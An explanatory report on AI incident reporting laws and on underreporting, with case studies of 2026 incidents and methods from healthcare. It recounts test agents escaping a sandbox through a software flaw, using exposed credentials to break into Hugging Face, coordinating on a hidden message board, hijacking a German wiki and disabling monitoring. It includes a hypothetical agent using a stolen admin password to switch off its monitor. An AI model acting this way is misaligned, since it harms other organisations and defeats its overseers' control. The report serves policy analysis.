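# How Mandatory Incident Reporting Changes Behaviour: Underreporting, Defensive Reporting and Safe Harbours in AI

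## What incident reporting laws require and what they leave to the company

An incident reporting law requires an organisation to tell a public authority when a defined kind of harmful or dangerous event happens in its operations. Airlines, hospitals, banks and chemical plants have worked under such laws for decades, but the laws covering AI are recent. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws. Each of these AI laws imposes a reporting duty with a set deadline.

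These duties are all hard to apply in practice when an AI system misbehaves on its developer's own servers. People on the ground can see an aircraft crash, but the only traces of this misbehaviour may be in logs that the developer keeps. The company that must report is then the first to know what happened, and often the only one. Officials learn of the event only if the company notices it, understands it, records it and chooses to report it, and the reporting duty directly governs only the last step.

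### From event to report

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution to an AI failure, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and a check that the incident falls within the database's scope. They studied databases that editors and software compile mostly from news stories, so the funnel needs some rearranging to fit reporting required by law.

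Suppose an AI agent is doing routine programming on its developer's servers. It comes across an administrator's password, uses it to switch off the software that monitors the agent, and keeps working unobserved for six hours.

Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported. In this case only the developer can, because the agent had no outside users. With a public chatbot, a customer or a journalist might notice first. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't look for incidents.

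Next, someone has to recognise that the event may be an AI incident. The engineer who finds the monitoring software down in the morning may blame a faulty update and restart it. Until someone asks whether the agent caused the failure, the company will treat it as an ordinary outage. The incident then has to be recorded, and this step can fail just as easily. If the ticket reads only "monitoring down overnight, restarted", a later investigation is about as unlikely as if the logs had been deleted.

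If the engineer does work it out and writes it up properly, the company's lawyers then compare the write-up with the legal definition. They check whether the agent was under test at the time and whether the episode made a catastrophe more likely. This scope check is where a legal duty differs most from the database funnel. The database applies it last, to a report that already exists, whereas under a reporting duty the company applies it midway through the process, in private, to facts that nobody outside has seen.

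If the lawyers conclude that the definition covers the event, an executive decides whether to report it, and someone drafts the report. Under SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, the state's form has only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York has adopted the same list (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, 2026). A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but SB 53 does not require it to.

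The authority has no control until then. California's Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. Members of the public can file reports too, which gives the state a second source, though an outsider could hardly have known about the agent and the password.

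Losses at these steps multiply, as Mengesha and colleagues point out about the biases in their funnel. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 incidents meet the legal definition and 80% of those reaching each step get past it. After the five steps of detection, recognition, recording, classification and the decision to report, about 33 remain (100 × 0.8⁵), so the reporting rate, meaning the share of incidents that the company reported, is 33%. If a heavy fine then persuades every executive to report whatever the lawyers have classed as reportable, the total rises only to 41, because the other 59 incidents were lost before the decision to report.

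### The duties in outline

The three American laws are very similar. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier obligations on "large" ones with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which Mengesha and colleagues summarise as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. The Illinois bill sets a high threshold for "catastrophic risk", limiting the term to events that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

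| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation (large developers only) | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
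| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then up to $3 million | 2027 or 2028 (accounts differ) |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest categories | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Office; otherwise national law decides | In practice, December 2027 and August 2028 |
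| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's law in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The penalties in the table come from the summary of the amending bill on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that the attorney general enforces the law and that private parties have no right to sue under it.

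Illinois's penalties are the same size, and its attorney general is also the sole enforcer (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the reporting duty from 1 January 2028, while *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026), says the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Both could be right if the duties begin a year after the law takes effect.

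None of these sums is large for the companies that would pay them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the leading developers earn far more than $500 million a year.

Europe has two reporting duties. One, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include AI for sifting job applicants and AI that serves as a safety part in a regulated product. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table.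 It must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the cause until it has told the authorities. SB 53's reporting section does not require an investigation.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change that date. But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because Article 73 places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, it can hardly bind anyone before a system can legally be high-risk. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counted incident reporting among the postponed obligations when negotiators reached the provisional deal. Even after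 the rules start, systems for the listed uses that are already on the market by the starting date will stay outside them unless their makers substantially modify them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendment also moves some reports from national authorities to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A company will usually report there if it built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underlying it.

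Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the European reporting duty most relevant to frontier developers today. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and has applied since 2 August 2025 under *Article 113*. As of May 2026, two months before Illinois acted, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident reports.

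### Learning and accountability

Governments want to learn from incident reports what goes wrong, how often and why, so that other companies and the state can prevent a repeat. They also want to use the reports to establish who was responsible and hold them accountable.

Lawmakers tend to want incident reporting to serve both learning and accountability. The European Commission's consultation notice on Article 73 (*AI Act*, 2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability. The text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate) puts more weight on learning, with a finding that reporting lets the government monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) interprets SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and let public bodies check companies' claims.

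A report that serves one purpose well can be dangerous to its author when used for the other. In the case of the agent that switched off its monitoring, the most useful sentence the developer could write might be: "We knew in March that agents could reach this password and put off the fix to meet a launch date." Every other developer would learn from it, but a prosecutor, or a lawyer acting for someone the agent had harmed, could use it against the company. A careful company will leave the sentence out, and may well tell its engineers not to write it down in the first place.

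Learning and penalties also call for different definitions of a reportable incident. An authority can learn from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and from odd cases that nobody yet understands. Penalties require a precise definition, because a company has to be able to tell when it is breaking the law, but a precise definition excludes many of the unclear cases from which an authority could learn early.

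A law can ease the conflict by penalising companies for failing to report incidents but not for having them. SB 53 partly does this, since it penalises missed reports and does not treat having an incident as a violation in itself. But the same penalty applies to a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework, and an honest account of how the agent got the password might reveal such a departure. Dropping all penalties would remove the fear of reporting, but also most of a reluctant company's reason to report.

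How close the report's recipient is to the enforcer also matters. In California, reports go to an emergency agency, while the attorney general brings the cases. In New York, they go to an office that will also make the rules and, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, enforce them. In Illinois, a developer must send its report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general's office, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, so the only official who can seek a penalty sees it from the start. In some places, confidentiality rules reduce the effect of this closeness.

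### Underreporting, minimisation and defensive reporting

*Underreporting* occurs when incidents that meet the legal definition do not reach the authority, whether or not anyone intended it. The engineer who restarted the monitoring software and blamed an update caused underreporting in good faith. An executive who reads a full account of the episode and withholds it also causes underreporting. The authority cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives no report in either.

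*Minimisation* means classifying an event narrowly so that it falls outside the reporting duty, or describing it so vaguely that the report is uninformative. The developer's lawyers might decide that the agent was "under evaluation" that night because the company evaluates all its agents continuously, and so file nothing. Or the company might file this: "An internal tool was briefly unavailable following unexpected agent activity. The issue has been resolved." Such a report counts towards the reporting rate, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. If the narrow classification is legally correct, minimisation is lawful because the event was never reportable, and any fault lies in the legislature's definition.

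In *defensive reporting*, by contrast, a company reports doubtful or trivial events mainly to avoid a penalty for failing to report a real incident. A developer worried about a $3 million fine might notify the state every time its monitoring software goes down, even during a power cut, and leave officials to find the one outage that an AI agent caused.

The wording of the trigger can push a company towards reporting too little or too much. California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, while New York also requires one when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has taken place. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) noted this difference when Hochul signed the first version of the New York law. A Californian developer with an ambiguous log therefore has some reason not to investigate it. In New York, the same developer would have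 72 hours to decide and face a penalty for guessing wrong, which gives it some reason to report first and investigate afterwards.

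## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the reporting law that did not apply

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It was one of the first publicly known cases of a frontier developer's agents attacking another company. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Most of what outsiders know comes from accounts that Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish, and California's attorney general has since used some of OpenAI's accounts against it in court.

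### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they could reach only Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, from 8 July agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them with the test, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on its production servers, collect more credentials and download four private code repositories.

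Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about a different problem, agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

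Accounts still conflict over whether OpenAI discovered the incident itself or learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The California Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The technical report partly supports each account. OpenAI's own alert did start the inquiry, but it concerned a later, separate attack, and OpenAI's monitoring had not led staff to the Hugging Face break-in while it was under way.

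OpenAI published within a day of making the connection. But by then the victim had gone public, called in law enforcement and held evidence with OpenAI's server name in it, so OpenAI had little reason to expect its part to stay hidden. Its promptness is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody else could trace.

OpenAI described earlier signs in its August report. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, and these grew into a shared message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders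 found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew of. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the break-out began the next day.

By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week before. The failure came after detection, somewhere between the on-call staff and their managers. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the press reported the admission the same day, in stories such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

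### The hearing and the proposed amendment

California legislators held a hearing on 10 August about the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The immediate reasons were that nobody had died or been hurt, the damage fell short of a catastrophe, and the agents had escaped during a safety evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained in July that SB 53 expressly excludes that kind of testing.

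Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-outs of their own within days, and those did not trigger California's reporting law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law therefore did not require any of the three leading developers to report that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reported. OpenAI still decided whom to tell, when and how much. If SB 53 had applied and its 15-day clock had started on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, well after OpenAI's first public statement on 21 July. But a 15-day deadline for the administrator-level compromise that responders found on 5 July would have expired on 20 July, the day before that statement.

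Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, made a broader complaint at the hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She added that no frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. The legislature therefore cannot easily tell whether developers are obeying the law or ignoring it, since there would be no reports in either case.

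State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Nobody can test the claim, and Wiener has a stake in it, but SB 1047 would have required outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Its LinkedIn post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, limited these to cases in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed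 it.

That wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which involved no third party, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal systems. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny", given its conduct while the bill was pending. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was not clear that an amendment could pass in time.

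### The German website

OpenAI did not announce an earlier incident, which took place in the spring. On 4 September, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents. The article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), cited new research and two people familiar with the matter. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits from May and June on the site, a programming wiki called DseWiki, and nobody had spotted them until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026).

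OpenAI then confirmed its role. Reuters had reported that the company's leadership knew about the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. SiliconANGLE reported OpenAI's explanation that it had seen the two events as different kinds of problem. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and followed its usual response process, with publication a day later. The wiki activity looked to OpenAI like another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and it had already described such behaviour in its research and in safety notes for GPT-5.6.

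The explanation is plausible. Mass editing of an obscure wiki did far less damage than a break-in at a major platform, and OpenAI had written on 28 July only that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. But a less flattering explanation fits equally well. Hugging Face had evidence against OpenAI in July, whereas no outsider had noticed the wiki incident. Two incidents are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, OpenAI's choice of label determined whether the public heard about an attack on someone else's property.

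No existing rule clearly required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web noted that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI's proposed amendment would probably not have covered the incident either, since the published accounts describe many edits but no theft of confidential information. OpenAI acknowledged the gap in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, writing that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. It promised a framework within weeks.

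### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI had meanwhile let in outside reviewers, which no law required. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They established that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

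The terms restricted what the investigators could ask about the company. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May, and METR's team concentrated on the last week of that period. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost nothing on what staff knew and when, which a regulator would need to judge whether a company had discovered an incident in time to report it. The main source on that question is OpenAI's own August report, so the most damaging dates in the public record come from OpenAI itself.

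### From disclosure to lawsuit

State attorneys general reacted within weeks. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In their letter, they warned that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws "based on facts already in the public record" (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI had published much of that record. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

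Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both general statutes much older than SB 53. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Assuming, only to show the scale, that a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants. The court order and the claim on profits threaten OpenAI more than the penalties do.

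Several passages in the complaint closely follow OpenAI's own publications. Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI had given the dates of those signs in its August report. The complaint's account of agents gaining administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems also matches that report. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state contrasts these findings with OpenAI's earlier assurances that it tested models in secure, monitored environments, and argues that the assurances were misleading.

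The suit shows that a developer can face legal action over an incident it had no duty to report, and that its voluntary account can supply part of the case. That could make company lawyers wary of candour, but Bonta also criticises OpenAI for saying too little. He alleges that the company "thwarted" the investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages in answer to its subpoenas. Silence about Hugging Face would hardly have protected OpenAI either, given the information the victim already held.

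OpenAI rejects the state's description of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In a fuller version of the statement, reproduced in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), OpenAI also said it had notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). As of early December, no court had ruled on the accusations.

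According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Both figures are the state's account of what OpenAI said and published. If they are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed no more than a third of the incidents, and the state learned the larger total by investigating.

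The 27 of 80 incidents that OpenAI made public are not a reporting rate, because public disclosures are different from reports to an authority. Nobody has shown that any of the 80 met SB 53's definition, and the state's own emergency office decided that the best-known one did not. The total also includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed and was willing to describe as a loss of control. The figures show how much a developer may leave unpublished when it can choose. They do not show whether OpenAI would have reported the other incidents if the law had required it to, or would have found reasons to classify them differently.

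## How underreporting is measured and how large it is

Calculating a reporting rate requires a count of all incidents, but an authority's files contain only the reported ones. Researchers in medicine and workplace safety have tried to estimate the total using records kept for other purposes, the overlap between two incomplete lists, and outside signs that reports are missing.

### Checking reports against other records

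The most direct method is to draw a random sample of cases, have experts search the full records for incidents, and check which of those incidents anyone reported. A large example is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG). The office sampled 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records, and physicians read the 420 cases the screening picked out. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

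The office then described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether staff had entered it in the incident reporting system. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which staff had entered 40. HHS OIG estimated from this that such systems captured 14% of harm events among Medicare patients. Severity made little difference, as staff had entered two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

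The 14% may be too low because hospitals answered two years after the events, and some may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability. The figure also covers only recording in hospitals' internal systems, a step before any report to an authority.

Hospitals did no better when the law required a report. State rules required them to report 35 of the same 293 events, and they submitted three reports, a compliance rate of at most 9%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these, and they reported five. Two of those they did not report had contributed to patients' deaths.

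The one-in-three figure is uncertain because it rests on only 15 events, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 12% to 62%. It probably also makes the hospitals look better than they were, because it leaves out reportable events that they never captured. Hospitals missed 49% of all harm events in the sample, and inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG sees an improvement since 2012, but part of it may be because the later review also counted events that hospitals had captured through other surveillance systems.

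Underreporting of drug side effects is even worse. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. Clinicians generally make these reports voluntarily, so the figures are a poor guide to how much they would report under a legal duty.

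Newer work has not replaced that estimate. A German study published in 2026, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, says the extent of underreporting is unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of reactions are reported. Reporting rates vary widely around the average. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

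Where a second set of records covers nearly every incident, a computer can compare it with the reports. When a nursing home resident in the United States is hospitalised after a fall with major injury, the hospital bills Medicare, and the home must record the fall in an assessment that it sends to the federal government. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) matched the bills with the assessments for the year to June 2023. Hospitals had billed for 42,236 such falls, and the homes had left out 18,369 of them, which gives a reporting rate of 57%. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a reporting rate as a regulator would want it, because the duty to report was clear, the reports went to an authority, and the sample was large.

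### Estimating what two lists both missed

Hospital bills are a good check on reporting because few serious falls are missing from them. Often, though, both of the available lists of incidents have large gaps. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by tagging some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

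Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator has reports of 60 incidents and an insurer has claims for 50, with 20 incidents on both lists. The regulator's list then contains 20 of the insurer's 50, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, its 60 reports are 40% of the total, which must be 150. In general:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both = (60 × 50) ÷ 20 = 150

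Together the lists hold 90 different incidents (60 + 50 − 20), so about 60 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. This is often false, because a fatal accident is likely to reach both the regulator and the insurer, while a minor one may reach neither. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. With 30 shared incidents instead of 20, the formula gives a total of 100 and only 20 unseen, so the regulator would think its reports more complete than they are.

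The estimate is too high if an incident on one list is less likely to be on the other, for instance because companies settle claims in exchange for silence. An overlap of 10 would imply 300 incidents. Clerical errors also inflate the estimate, since a wrong date can make one incident look like two. A third list lets statisticians correct for some of the dependence, but adding lists can't account for incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

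Boden and Ozonoff (2008) applied capture-recapture to American workplace injuries, matching the injuries employers reported in a government survey with workers' compensation claims. Here too, the two sources are probably not independent, because an employer that keeps careful injury records probably also helps its workers to file claims. That would make the estimate of missing injuries too low.

### Signs that reports are missing

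When researchers have no second list to compare with, they use something that should move with the true number of incidents. Economists, for example, have used share prices to look for cyberattacks that companies withheld. An implausibly low count can also be a sign of underreporting. HHS OIG found that the nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that appeared in hospital bills. This is partly because leaving out falls lowers the rate, but an unusually good figure is still worth checking.

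Canadian hospitals have had to report serious drug reactions since December 2019. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) gives them 30 days from the day the hospital first documents the reaction, so the deadline never applies to a reaction that nobody records. Under this duty, hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9%, according to a government evaluation described by the Western Standard, a news site. Yet nearly half of the country's hospitals had filed nothing, according to NBHC's *Analysis finds nearly 50% of hospitals across Canada failed to report* (2023). Some of them may be small enough to have had nothing to report, but that is unlikely to explain all of them.

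A record review at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, makes the innocent explanation harder to believe. Among 500 patients treated between 2018 and 2021, the reviewers found 302 serious adverse events. The hospital had reported none of them to the national regulator, before or after reporting became mandatory. The reviewers counted any undesirable medical event in a patient who had received a drug, but the law covers only reactions to the drug, so probably only some of the 302 were reportable.

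### Honest failure and strategic silence

Staff may fail to report an event because they do not notice it, do not know that a rule covers it, or are too busy to fill in the form. Strategic silence is when someone knows or strongly suspects that an event is reportable but withholds it because reporting it would have bad consequences for them. A government that wants more reports needs to know which problem it has, because training and a clear list of reportable events can reduce honest failures but will do little about a hospital that understands the rule and ignores it.

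None of the counts above separates the two, and most of the evidence on motives comes from asking people. In the 2012 hospital review, administrators thought that staff had not seen the event as reportable in 62% of all cases, and that in another 25% staff normally reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. The administrators were guessing at their colleagues' thinking two years later, and had good reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

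However, the pattern of reports gives them some support. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events linked to catheters, such as infections. A fall is at least as embarrassing for a hospital as a urinary infection, so training and habit explain the difference better than concealment does. None of the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed kept a list of the events that staff had to report.

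Classification errors are harder to interpret. In the 2025 memo, one hospital had not reported a gut infection because it considered that the patient had arrived with it. The government's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. HHS OIG attributes such cases largely to confusion over the rules. That may be right, but the error also meant the hospital filed one fewer report, and the memo contains no evidence on whether anyone there knew the classification was wrong. The companion review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, likewise found that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly, which they could have done through misunderstanding or because it was convenient.

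Surveys suggest that health workers fail to report more often because of ignorance or lethargy than because they fear legal consequences. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. Ignorance of what or how to report came up in 86% of them, "lethargy", which includes lack of time, in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. The shares of respondents who gave these reasons were lower. In studies that covered each reason, on average about 38% of respondents cited ignorance, 33% lethargy and 20% legal fears.

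Surveys like these probably understate fear as a reason for not reporting, because people admit to being busy more readily than to hiding something. They are also a weak guide to AI companies, because a developer that reports a runaway agent implicates itself, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting a problem with a manufacturer's drug.

Nursing homes are more like the developer, since a reported fall counts against the home in public quality ratings. They will also almost certainly know when a resident has gone to hospital, although they may learn only later how bad the injury was. For-profit homes left out 45% of the falls, nonprofit homes 39% and even government-owned homes 33%, as one would expect if financial incentives discouraged reporting. But this comparison does not adjust for the mix of residents, and homes left out 54% of falls among short-stay residents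 and 27% among long-stay ones. HHS OIG did not try to determine why homes failed to report falls.

A better study would need evidence of what staff knew at the time, such as internal messages, or a comparison of similar incidents that differ only in how much reporting them would hurt the reporter.

### What an estimate for AI would need

The closest equivalent in AI is a study of self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports a month. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would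 be a perfect match), so the number of incidents in the database was a poor guide to the number of reported collisions.

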